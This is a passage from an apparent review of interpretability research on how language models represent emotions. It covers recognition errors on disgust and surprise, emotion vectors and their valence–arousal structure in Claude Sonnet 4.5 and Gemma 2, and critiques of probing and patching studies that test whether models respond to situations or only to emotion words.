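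Larger models have trouble with disgust too. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on dialogue from the TV series *Friends*. On disgust, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.40 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion had 0.37, and they labelled many of the disgusted lines "anger" or "neutral". Yet both did about as well on surprise as on anger, and they did worst on fear, at 0.33 and 0.30. Fear is rare in these dialogues, which lowers F1, and people often disagreed about the same lines. Still, an emotion that is easy to recognise in written reports of events can evidently be hard to recognise in conversation, which a fixed property of a model's features can't explain.

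### Surprise and joy

Surprise poses a different problem because it can accompany almost any other emotion. *On the Complementarity of Images and Text for the Expression of Emotions* (2022) counted the labels that different people gave to the same social media post. The most frequent combination was joy and surprise, with 150 cases, followed by surprise and disgust, with 126. Someone who wins a prize draw they had forgotten entering is both surprised and happy. If they were asked to describe a surprising event, a model that answers "joy" is marked wrong, even though they felt joy too.

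The link between joy and surprise is less consistent than the one between anger and disgust. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) compared two annotators who could give a text several labels. One combined anger with disgust 2.31 times as often as chance would predict, and the other did so 1.24 times as often. The first also combined joy with surprise 1.42 times as often as chance would predict, but this pair was not among the strongest for the second.

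The data of Shu and colleagues include texts from enISEAR, which covers seven emotions but not surprise. The surprise texts must therefore come from other collections, with different writers and instructions. Surprise could be harder for models to recognise partly because people produced those texts differently.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 social media posts, divided equally among the six emotions, and asked other people to guess which emotion the writers had meant to express in some of them. These readers did worst on surprise (0.35) and disgust (0.38), the same two emotions as the models. Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model given only the text and no training examples, scored 0.30 on surprise and 0.29 on disgust.

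The texts contain more evidence of surprise than the readers used. A smaller model that Bagdon and colleagues trained on the writers' own labels reached 0.48 from the text of the posts, and 0.64 when it was trained and tested on the writers' descriptions of the events. It may have learned to recognise surprise, or only what people tend to write about when a survey asks for a surprising event. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) trained two Mistral models to rate the intensity of emotions. Scores for surprise rose from 41.6 to 62.3, but surprise and disgust still scored lower than the other emotions.

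Researchers could estimate how much of the problem comes from allowing only one answer by checking the model's second choice for each surprise text that it labels "joy". If the second choice is usually "surprise", the model has detected the surprise and the scoring hides it. If it is usually something else, the surprise features do not distinguish these texts from ordinary joyful texts. The same check would work for disgusted texts that a model labels "anger", especially if the researchers separated texts about spoiled food from texts about bad behaviour. A model that misses disgust only in the texts about bad behaviour would have much the same difficulty as an English-speaking reader.

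## How are emotions arranged in the model's internal space?

Researchers can map how a model arranges emotions by measuring how similar its activations are for different emotions. For example, a model that often mistakes disgust for anger, but rarely for joy, presumably has more similar activations for disgust and anger. Researchers can then compare the map with arrangements that psychologists have proposed, such as valence and arousal. The most detailed map so far, of Claude Sonnet 4.5, is in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026). It is based on a direction in the model's activations for each of 171 emotions.

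### How to build an emotion vector

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. Each story is about a character who feels the emotion, but the text does not use the emotion's name. The topics are the same for every emotion, as in the dialogues of Lee and colleagues.

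They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. If μₑ is the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion e, its vector is

vₑ = μₑ − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ₁₇₁) / 171

Suppose a model had only two numbers in each activation and the list had three emotions, whose overall average is (4, 4):

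| Emotion | Average activation | Emotion vector |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | (8, 5) | (4, 1) |
| Fear | (2, 6) | (−2, 2) |
| Sadness | (2, 1) | (−2, −3) |

Joy and sadness point in almost the same direction before the subtraction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, which falls to −0.74 afterwards. An emotion vector therefore describes how an emotion differs from the others on the list, and a different list would give different vectors. If the list contained only fear and sadness, the same procedure would give them opposite vectors, (0, 2.5) and (0, −2.5).

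Activations also vary for reasons unrelated to emotion. To correct for this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the main directions along which those activations varied, which together accounted for half of the variance. In a final step, they removed these directions from every emotion vector. This can also remove some information about emotion. If neutral texts in the example varied only in the second number, removing it would leave joy at 4 and both fear and sadness at −2, making fear and sadness indistinguishable. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so the loss should be much smaller. The main findings also held without this step.

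### The map in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Similar emotions had similar vectors. Fear was close to anxiety and sadness was close to grief, while joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten groups, one group contained joy, excitement and elation, and another contained anger, hostility and frustration.

The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. (Some of the study's figures give 27% and 14%.) A 1977 study by James Russell and Albert Mehrabian provides human ratings for 45 of the emotions. Positions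 on the first component correlated with the valence ratings at r = 0.81, and positions on the second with the arousal ratings at r = 0.66, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The two components explain 41% of the variance, so more than half of the variation among the emotions lies in other directions. This makes sense, since fear and anger have similar valence and arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the map "particularly surprising". They think a simple embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, might show a similar structure in the stories, or even in the emotion words alone. They treat the map as a sanity check, a sign that the vectors represent emotions.

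### The same map in an open model

The original stories are not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompt. In a manual check of 300 stories, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. Hollowell studied the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, so assistant training can't explain the result.

At layer 31 of 46, the first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72. The second explained 13.4% and correlated with arousal ratings at 0.67. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 45 rated emotions. The 95% interval for the valence correlation is 0.54 to 0.85, which includes the figure for Claude.

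Some emotions don't clearly belong to one group. The clustering method starts from random points, and about a third of the assignments changed from one run to the next, although the groups around joy, anger and fear were fairly stable. "Infatuated" hardly fits in any group. Its nearest neighbour is "aroused", at a cosine similarity of 0.55, and its similarity to every other emotion is 0.28 or lower.

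Since Claude wrote every story, the map might describe Claude's fiction better than it describes emotion. Hollowell therefore checked which vectors are active together in ordinary text, using the documents that activated them most. The pattern correlated with the similarities between the vectors (r = 0.91). But vectors with similar directions tend to be active on the same tokens whatever they represent, so some of this correlation would be expected anyway. Random vectors with the same similarities to one another would have been a useful comparison.

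### What changes with depth

Hollowell also mapped the emotions at every layer. To compare two layers, Hollowell computed the cosine similarities between all pairs of emotions at each layer and measured how closely the two sets agreed. Agreement with layer 31 stays at about 0.9 up to layer 21, rises steeply between layers 22 and 26, and is 0.999 from layer 27 to layer 34. The correlation with valence ratings also rises, from an average of 0.47 in the first 22 layers to 0.74 in layers 27 to 34.

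In the same region, projecting an emotion vector onto the vocabulary begins to rank the emotion's own name higher. This projection, a version of the logit lens, gives a score to each of Gemma's 256,000 tokens. The emotion's name typically ranked about 23,700th at layer 22 and about 5,400th at layer 23.

This reorganisation halfway through the network is unlikely to be a general rule, although the emotion of a text also becomes readable in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The map settled by layer 7 of 26 in the 2-billion models and by layer 9 or 10 of 42 in the 9-billion models. In both sizes, the typical emotion word ranked in the top 10,000 from the first layer. Only the two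 27-billion models showed the late change, but they also differ in training, because Google trained the smaller ones to imitate a larger model. The late change in word ranks could even come from the projection, which works less well far from the final layer.

### The map before the first layer

Hollowell tested how much of this arrangement depends on the network's layers. Before its first layer, a model looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which gives the token the same list of numbers regardless of the text around it. Hollowell looked up the tokens of the same stories in Gemma 2 27B's table, averaged their embeddings from the 50th token onward, and then carried out the same subtraction and cleaning, without running any layers.

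| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the map at layer 31 | 0.88 | 1 |
| First component, share of variance | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The averaged embeddings match the map at layer 31 almost as well as the first 12 layers do (0.88 against 0.89). By this measure, nearly half of the network hardly moves the arrangement toward its later form. The embeddings also produce much the same ten groups as layer 31. The two sets of groups are about as similar as the least similar runs at layer 31 are to each other.

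The follow-up found the same in all six Gemma 2 models, with valence correlations between 0.48 and 0.51 and arousal correlations between 0.12 and 0.18. Without the cleaning, however, the valence correlation was close to zero in the 2B and 9B models and 0.38 in the 27B models. In the smaller models, whatever dominates neutral text evidently also dominates the raw averages and hides valence.

Another test in the follow-up used no language model to process the stories. It split the topics into two halves and, in each half, described every emotion by the words in its stories. An emotion's description from one half correctly matched the same emotion in the other half, out of all 171, about 88% of the time. Leaving out single-word emotion names made no difference. The prompt kept the word "sad" out of the sad stories, but presumably allowed words like "tears" and "funeral", and such words are enough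 to identify most of the emotions.

### What can the map show about understanding?

An average of embeddings ignores word order, so it is the same for "She was relieved, not angry" and "She was angry, not relieved", even though the two sentences imply opposite emotions. If a method that can't distinguish these sentences produces most of the map, then the map is weak evidence that a model understands emotional situations.

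The baseline also doesn't show that the model fails to understand the stories. A system that understood every story perfectly would still place grief near sadness, because the words in sad stories go with the events they describe. A system that only tracked the words would produce much the same map, so we can't use the map to tell which kind of system the model is.

The 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models have nearly identical maps, with an agreement above 0.99, yet Shu, Singh and ElSherief found that the 9B model recognises disgust much better. A model can apparently have disgust in the right place on the map and still often fail to recognise it. Each point on the map is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging removes the details that determine what a particular person feels.

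The layers' additions to the embeddings are therefore more informative than the map itself. The rise in valence from 0.48 to 0.72 suggests that context improves the arrangement. For single texts, Bollepally and colleagues' probe also did somewhat better than word counts.

Arousal seems to gain the most, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build it. That would fit the idea that intensity depends more on the situation than on single words. But the figure of 0.18 is for the second component only, and in the early layers of Gemma 2 27B, arousal matches the first or third component better. So the embeddings may contain more information about arousal than this figure suggests. A fairer baseline would predict the arousal ratings from several components at once and test the prediction on emotions left out of the fit.

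### Is there an arousal axis?

Hollowell does not count the arousal correlation as replicated in Gemma 2 27B, although its value there (0.67) is close to the one in Claude (0.66). The correlation changes sign across layers, from −0.28 at layer 10 to 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and is reliably positive only from layer 27 onward. Arousal also no longer correlates with the second component when the analysis includes only the 45 rated emotions instead of all 171.

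Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, had found no such component at all. They worked with one Llama and two Qwen models and took their texts from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels. For each emotion, they averaged the activation at the last token and subtracted the average for neutral comments. In Llama 3.1 8B, one component matched valence at r = 0.89, but the best match for arousal was 0.54. (The ratings here came from the model itself, which the researchers had asked how pleasant and how intense each emotion is.)

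A weighted combination of several components did much better on arousal, at 0.87, but with only 27 emotions, such a combination can match almost any ratings fairly well. Sun and colleagues also tested their axes on 44,728 single words that people had rated, and found correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the low arousal correlation to missing context, because it is usually hard to tell from an isolated word how intense a situation is.

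Hollowell attributes the disagreement to the number of emotions. When the analysis of Gemma used random sets of 27 of the 171 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two sets out of three, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The follow-up study fitted the components to three lists of emotions, each with its own human ratings, and counted how many of the six Gemma 2 models had arousal on the second component. None did with 45 emotions, two did with 126, and five did with 161. This trend fits Hollowell's explanation, but the longer lists also differ in which emotions they contain and who rated them, and when Hollowell repeated the analysis on resampled lists, the result varied between samples in every model.

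The instability probably comes from the method. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, and in Gemma 2 27B the second and third components explain similar shares, 13.4% and 11.6%. If the shares were equal, any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would do equally well, and a few changes to the list of emotions would determine where the components fall. With the 45 rated emotions, arousal moved from the second component to the third in all six models, where it correlated with the ratings at 0.67 to 0.77. Whether the activations contain arousal therefore matters more than which component it falls on, and in Gemma 2 they appear to contain it.

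The number of emotions can't fully explain the low figure in Llama, where no single component exceeded 0.54, if one component does so much better in Gemma with 45 emotions. The texts may matter, since Reddit comments are less uniform than stories written to order. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, built vectors for six emotions from three sets of stories and four sets of images. The match with human valence ratings was fairly stable across these sources, but the match with arousal ratings varied widely. The vectors from one set of photographed faces placed disgust closer to happiness than those from the other sources did.

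### How many dimensions does emotion take up?

Some researchers describe the emotions in a model as occupying a low-dimensional space. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they interpret the first component of this space as valence, the second as dominance, the third as the tendency to approach or avoid something, and the fourth as arousal. The order of the emotions along the first three components changed little from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.87.

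The names of the components are less certain than the order of the emotions along them. Reichman and colleagues chose the names by looking at which emotions lay at each end, without comparing the positions with human ratings, and with only nine emotion categories, several names can fit the same order. Happiness and surprise lie opposite fear on both the first and second components, so calling one valence and the other dominance is partly subjective. Anger falls on the avoidance side of the third component, although angry people often approach whatever angered them. "Low-dimensional" is also relative, since the researchers steered the model with 40 directions, which is few compared with the 4,096 numbers in an activation but far more than two or three.

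Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, argue against a strictly low-dimensional space. They asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to label GoEmotions comments and kept those that the models got right. As the distance between two emotions, they used the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell them apart. To count dimensions, they used the participation ratio,

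D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one component. If k components share the variance equally, D is k, and if one component has nearly all of it, D is close to 1. For Gemma 2 9B, D was about 17, although the map had only 20 emotions and so at most 19 dimensions. Hollowell obtained a value of about 7.5 for the same size of model with 171 emotions.

The way Choi and Weber measured distance may explain much of this gap. Their classifiers distinguished most pairs of emotions in Gemma more than 90% of the time, so nearly all the distances are about equal. Three points that are all equally far apart need two dimensions, four need three, and 20 need 19. A measure that barely separates near neighbours from distant ones will therefore make any set of emotions look high-dimensional. The lower value is probably closer to the truth for these models, but even at that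 value, valence and arousal leave out a good deal.

Choi and Weber found that emotions form a V on the first two dimensions, with neutral at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. The V arises because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. Sun and colleagues found a circle, like the one Russell proposed for human emotions in 1980. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Sun and colleagues subtracted the neutral comments from everything and so had no neutral point to plot. They also drew their circle on axes already fitted to valence and arousal ratings.

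### Trees of emotions

Psychologists have also arranged emotions as a tree, with optimism as a kind of joy and joy as one of a few main branches. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for such a tree in Llama 3.1 models. They used the probabilities of the next word, so their result describes the models' answers and not their activations. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 descriptions of situations. After each one, the researchers added "The emotion in this sentence is" and recorded the probabilities of 135 emotion words. If Yₙᵢ is the probability of word i after description n, then

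Cᵢⱼ = Y₁ᵢY₁ⱼ + Y₂ᵢY₂ⱼ + Y₃ᵢY₃ⱼ + …

is large when the model considers words i and j likely in the same situations.

Suppose C is 4 for optimism and joy, and its total over all words is 10 for optimism and 40 for joy. Joy then makes up 4/10 of optimism's total, while optimism makes up only 4/40 of joy's. Optimism becomes a branch of joy if the first share exceeds a chosen threshold and is larger than the second. GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. The Llama models' trees grew deeper as model size increased from 8 billion to 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and their branches resembled how people group emotions.

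The threshold ensures that the two words are related, but the second condition is a poor test of which is more general. Both shares have the same numerator, so the parent is always the word with the larger total (here 40 rather than 10), which is roughly the word the model predicts more often. "Joy" may sit above "optimism" because joy includes optimism, or because it is a more common answer to the question.

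Another result from the same study supports the broad families without relying on this rule. GPT-4o wrote new scenarios that implied each of the 135 emotions without naming it. Llama 3.1 405B chose the exact word only 15% of the time, but it chose a word from the correct family, out of six, 87% of the time. Always answering with a word for sadness, the largest family, would have given the correct family 27% of the time. In Gemma, averaged embeddings already produce families about this broad, so choosing the right word within a family would be better evidence that a model has interpreted the situation.

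## Do the representations respond to situations or to emotion words?

A probe that detects sadness in "I was devastated by the loss" may be responding only to the word "devastated". The same could be true of the neurons, features and directions that researchers have found using emotional texts. Lee and colleagues, for instance, acknowledged that their emotion neurons might respond to related words.

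Removing the emotion words from a text only partly tests whether a model responds to the situation. A story about a funeral still contains "funeral" and "coffin", and a model could associate those words with sadness without working out what happened to whom. In the example of the tyrant's death, "passed away" suggests grief, but the writer feels relief. The evidence therefore has to rule out responses to both emotion words and other words that tend to go with an emotion, but most experiments address only emotion words.

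### How many emotion words do the usual texts contain?

Keeman argues that every earlier study used texts with explicit emotion words, and names crowd-enVENT as one of the sources. This is an exaggeration for crowd-enVENT, whose writers were answering a question that already named the emotion, so they didn't need to repeat it. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" and "A housemate came at me with a knife" contain no emotion word. Other answers do, but Keeman doesn't say how many.

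A later paper, *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), wrongly makes the same claim about the stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used to build their emotion vectors. The prompt for the stories, which Hollowell reprints, forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms. In a sample of 300 stories written from this prompt, Hollowell found none that used its own emotion word. However, the prompt also calls for physical sensations and body language, so the stories probably share other telltale words, such as words for a racing heart.

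### Ninety-six stories without emotion words

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short stories, 12 for each of eight emotions, with four on each of three topics. None of them names an emotion or describes a person's inner state. In one story about grief, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a man's photo stands beside a small urn. Another 96 stories cover the same topics without the emotion. For comparison, Keeman chose 80 crowd-enVENT texts that do contain emotion words, ten per emotion. (One of the eight emotions is anticipation, which crowd-enVENT doesn't have as a label, and Keeman doesn't explain which texts represent it.)

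Keeman used Tak and colleagues' prompt, which includes two solved examples, and trained probes on the last token in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Keeman reports the probes' performance as AUROC. For telling emotional stories from neutral ones, this is the share of emotional-neutral pairs in which the probe scores the emotional story higher, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

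Probes separated the emotional stories from the neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models, with AUROCs of at least 0.999. They reached this level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. The table shows the layer where this happened and how well other probes distinguished the eight emotions.

| Model | Emotional or neutral: layer | Eight emotions: crowd-enVENT | Eight emotions: stories |
|---|---|---|---|
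| Llama 3.2 1B, instruct | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Distinguishing the eight emotions became 1% to 7% worse without emotion words, and the larger models lost the least. The solved examples, which contain the words "joy" and "sadness", don't explain the success on the stories. When Keeman left them out for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the score rose from 0.934 to 0.938.

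These scores are good, but not quite as good as they look. Keeman compares them with a chance level of 12.5%, which applies to accuracy with eight options, whereas chance for AUROC is 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 can also get quite a few answers wrong, because it classifies a grief story correctly only if the story scores higher for grief than for each of the seven other emotions.

The best evidence against simple word detection is that probes Keeman trained on the crowd-enVENT texts scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the stories, which don't contain emotion words like "furious". A probe that detected only such words would have scored about 0.5.

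Transfer in the other direction worked better, with scores of 0.92 to 0.96. Keeman concludes that the stories produce a purer emotion signal. A simpler explanation is that texts with emotion words are easier for any probe to classify. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, training on the other set instead of the same one lowers the score by 0.050 on the crowd-enVENT texts and 0.056 on the stories, so the two directions are nearly equal. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the drops are 0.075 and 0.124, so some of the asymmetry remains.

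However, these results don't rule out the possibility that the probes detect words merely associated with an emotion, such as "urn". Keeman compared the stories with lists of emotion words and found very few matches, but a probe can also learn from words that aren't on those lists. Each emotion has four stories on each topic, so a probe tested on one story had nearly always been trained on others with the same emotion and topic. Training on two topics and testing on the third would be a stricter test, as would comparing the probes with a classifier trained on word counts.

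Keeman checked whether the activations for an emotion resemble each other across topics. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. Grief came closest to significance, in one Llama and one Gemma model. With so few stories, though, the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences as small as those observed. In four of the six models, activations grouped more by which set a text came from than by its emotion.

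### Emotional or just vivid?

The emotional stories are richer than their neutral counterparts, so a probe might be detecting vivid writing rather than emotion. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 detailed neutral stories about subjects such as watchmaking, cave formations and canal locks. These roughly matched the emotional stories in length, sentence structure and sensory detail. At layer 10 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the probe for emotional text classified none of the 24 as emotional. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional stories.

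This is a useful control, and it makes vividness alone an unlikely explanation. But the new stories also have no human stakes, conflict or danger, and the original neutral stories have people but little vivid detail. A probe that detects vivid scenes with people in them could therefore pass both tests. The missing control is an equally vivid story about people to whom nothing important happens.

The result also weakens the claim that the model understands the situation in its early layers. At the lowest layer, the detailed neutral stories had an average probability of 0.32, and some scored above 0.5. Keeman attributes this to overlapping vocabulary. The average fell below 0.17 by layer 7 and reached 0.04 by layer 10. At layer 4, where the probe first separated the main sets perfectly, it therefore probably still relied partly on words. (Keeman describes the lowest layer as the token embeddings,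 but the last token is the same colon in every prompt and so has the same embedding. The scores more likely come from just after the first layer.)

### One mechanism or two?

Keeman concludes that models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects whether a text is emotional and another that identifies the emotion. Early layers can detect that a text is emotional even if it contains no emotion words, but identifying the emotion takes more layers and partly depends on such words.

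A single mechanism would produce the same results if one task is easier than the other. Suppose that the scores for two groups of texts follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Now suppose that emotional and neutral texts are four times as far apart as grief and the other emotions, and that one process doubles both gaps every few layers.

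| Stage | Gap, emotional and neutral | AUROC | Gap, grief and other emotions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Middle | 8 | 1.000 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Late | 16 | 1.000 | 4 | 0.998 |

Even with only one process, detection is almost perfect from the start while identification keeps improving. If removing the emotion words halves both gaps in the late stage, detection stays at 1.000 and identification falls from 0.998 to 0.92. These results reproduce both of Keeman's main findings.

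To show that the mechanisms are separate, a researcher could look for a component whose removal stops the model from identifying grief but leaves it able to tell that the story is emotional. A second component with the opposite effect would make the case much stronger. Keeman measured only whether the model named the right emotion after each knockout, so those results can't show that the mechanisms are separate.

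The knockouts do show that the stories are harder for the smallest model. Removing the attention output of layer 9 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B lowered accuracy by 52.5% on the crowd-enVENT texts and by 91.7% on the stories. Layer 9 is the first of the layers where Tak and colleagues think attention gathers the emotion, so the same step seems to matter when no emotion word is present. Keeman calls an attention layer critical if removing it lowers accuracy by more than 20%. The same model had one critical attention layer for the crowd-enVENT texts and 12 for the stories (13 in one passage of the paper). The two 8-billion-parameter models had at most one for either set of texts, and the Gemma models had none.

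Keeman takes the difference in the small model to mean that emotion words provide a shortcut, and that without them the model has to combine information over nearly all its layers. That may be true, but the model may also choose its answers to the stories by smaller margins. If "grief" scores only slightly higher than "terror", almost any damage can change the answer, even if the damaged layer has nothing to do with grief.

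The evidence from attention patterns is inconclusive. Keeman reports that the last token attends to the same things in both sets, mostly punctuation and the words "joy" and "sadness" in the solved examples. But a heat map in the same study shows that attention to emotion words differs between the sets in the middle and later layers.

### What did the patches transfer?

Keeman's main causal evidence comes from patching activations from the crowd-enVENT texts into the stories. When both texts had the same emotion, the patch succeeded in up to seven of eight pairs (87.5%). When the emotions differed, such as when activations from a rage text were patched into a grief story, it succeeded in all 17 pairs. According to Keeman, the patch therefore transfers only a general signal that something emotional is happening, which helps the model identify the grief from the story itself.

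This interpretation conflicts with Keeman's definition of success. In the main text and a caption, Keeman counts a patch as successful if the model's prediction shifts toward the emotion of the source text. By that definition, the rage patch moved the model toward "rage", so it carried a particular emotion. Keeman's conclusion would make sense if success meant that the model answered "grief", but Keeman never defines it that way.

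The stated definition would also explain why patches with the same emotion succeeded less often. If the model already answers "grief", a patch from another grief text can hardly shift it further toward that answer. We would need the scoring code to tell which definition Keeman used. Until that is clear, the patching result doesn't support two mechanisms, and if Keeman did use the stated definition, the result counts against his account of what the patch transfers.

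### A larger set of stories

AIPsy-Affect extends the original stories to 480 texts. It has 192 emotional stories, four for each combination of eight emotions and six topics, and each has a matched neutral version. The remaining texts are 48 stories with milder emotions and 48 detailed neutral ones. In one emotional story, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%, and the brother co-signed the account. The two versions share the same people and most of the same objects, and they are 82 and 81 words long.

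Keeman checked the set with two word lists and a small classifier. One list flagged 441 strongly positive or negative words, none of which names an emotion. The emotional and neutral stories still scored differently on that list, because of words such as "death" and "died". The matched pairs therefore avoid emotion words but contain other words that reveal which version is emotional. In the college fund story, for example, "withdrawal" and "zero balance" appear only in the emotional version.

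A stricter pair would have the same words in a different order. "Anna beat Ben in the final" and "Ben beat Anna in the final" imply opposite emotions for Ben, but counting the words in each sentence cannot distinguish them.

The classifier, trained on Reddit comments with seven labels, gave the emotional stories an average 0.44 probability of being emotional and the neutral versions 0.24. But it identified the correct emotion for only 5.2% of the stories, below the chance level of 14.3%, and mostly predicted "disgust". Its accuracy on crowd-enVENT texts with emotion words was 82.5%.

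Keeman regards this as another case of detecting emotion without identifying it. But the classifier may have learned to rely on emotion words, or the stories may not convey the intended emotions clearly. The high probe scores on the original stories don't show that the stories are clear, because those probes could have learned how Keeman writes about each emotion. Keeman wrote all the stories alone and did not have independent readers check them. Asking people to name the emotion in each story would be an easy way to test whether the stories are clear.

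### Changing a single number

Sofroniew and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, then checking whether the matching emotion vector became active. In other prompts, they changed only a number, such as the dose of Tylenol a user reports having taken. Tylenol is a painkiller that is dangerous in large amounts. As the reported dose increased, the vector for fear became more active and the vector for calm became less active.

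The number test is the best of these controls because every other word stays the same, so neither emotion words nor medical vocabulary can explain the change. The model has to combine the number with what it knows about the drug. A vector that responded to large numbers in general would behave differently, since a higher number is alarming for a dose but reassuring for months of savings. Still, the test shows that the vector follows how dangerous the situation is, which is not quite the same as how afraid someone feels.

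Hollowell tried the test with implied emotions on the base version of Gemma 2 27B and got much weaker results. The intended emotion's vector was not the most active in any of the 12 scenarios. Some vectors were generally more active than others regardless of the text. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the scenarios, the intended emotion was among the top 15 in all 12. But Hollowell introduced this correction only after the original test had failed, and treats the result as a clue. Hollowell also measured at the last token of the user's message, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues measured at the start of the assistant's turn, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

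### Removing telltale words from real texts

Shu and colleagues used a broader definition of telltale words. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, they identified the words and pairs of words most closely associated with one label and removed every text that contained any of them. Such words can include "spider" as well as "afraid". They also used the same number of texts for each emotion.

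Rescaling the SAE features raised the models' average F1 score from 0.54 to 0.65 on the remaining texts and from 0.60 to 0.70 on the full collection. The researchers didn't retrain the scaling factors for the new test, so the improvement doesn't depend on those particular words or on an uneven mix of labels.

The scores without rescaling are more relevant here. They fell by only 0.06 when the most telltale words were gone, so most of the models' ability to infer emotions from these texts doesn't depend on such words. Part of that drop may come from balancing the labels. However, many weaker clues remain, and several together could still identify an emotion.

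### Where do the emotion vectors respond most strongly?

Another way to find out what a vector detects is to look for the words that activate it most in ordinary text. Hollowell ran 47,274 documents through Gemma 2 27B and found the token that most activated each of the 171 emotion vectors. For 90 of the vectors (52.6%), that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, whitespace, or a function word such as "the".

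| Kind of token | Share of the 171 vectors |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 21.1% |
| Punctuation or symbol | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 11.7% |
| Function word | 6.4% |

Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66.0% of the time, so part of the effect comes from looking only at extreme values. Many of the numerals come from chat logs in which names had been replaced by codes, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". In these cases the passage is emotional and the digit stands in for a person's name. Peaks on punctuation are also compatible with a real representation, since Tigges and colleagues found that information about sentiment collects at commas and full stops in language models.

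The strongest activations give little evidence that the vectors detect the names of their emotions. Hollowell examined the 20 most activating documents for each emotion, 3,420 in all. Only 148 contained the emotion's name, and the name was the most activating token in nine of those.

The surrounding passages mostly fit the emotion, but most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. The peaks in those passages fell on contractions such as "don't" or on references to figures, and a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both emotions.

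Related vectors also responded to the same few passages. The top-20 lists for sixteen vectors for kinds of fear had 320 places in total but only 72 distinct peaks. Hollowell compares these vectors to a single detector for racing hearts. This may be because the prompt for the stories told Claude to convey emotions through physical sensations. If so, the fear vectors partly represent how fiction describes a frightened body, and they might respond less to a frightening situation described plainly. The dose experiment suggests that the corresponding vector in Claude can respond to more than these physical descriptions.

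### Features for festivals and waiting

Some features that researchers found with emotional texts were about the setting. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, looked for SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B that responded to particular emotions, then projected them onto the vocabulary to see which words each promoted. The top feature for excitement promoted "festival", "concert" and "camping". The one for boredom promoted "wait" and "patience", and the one for confusion promoted "street" and "sidewalk".

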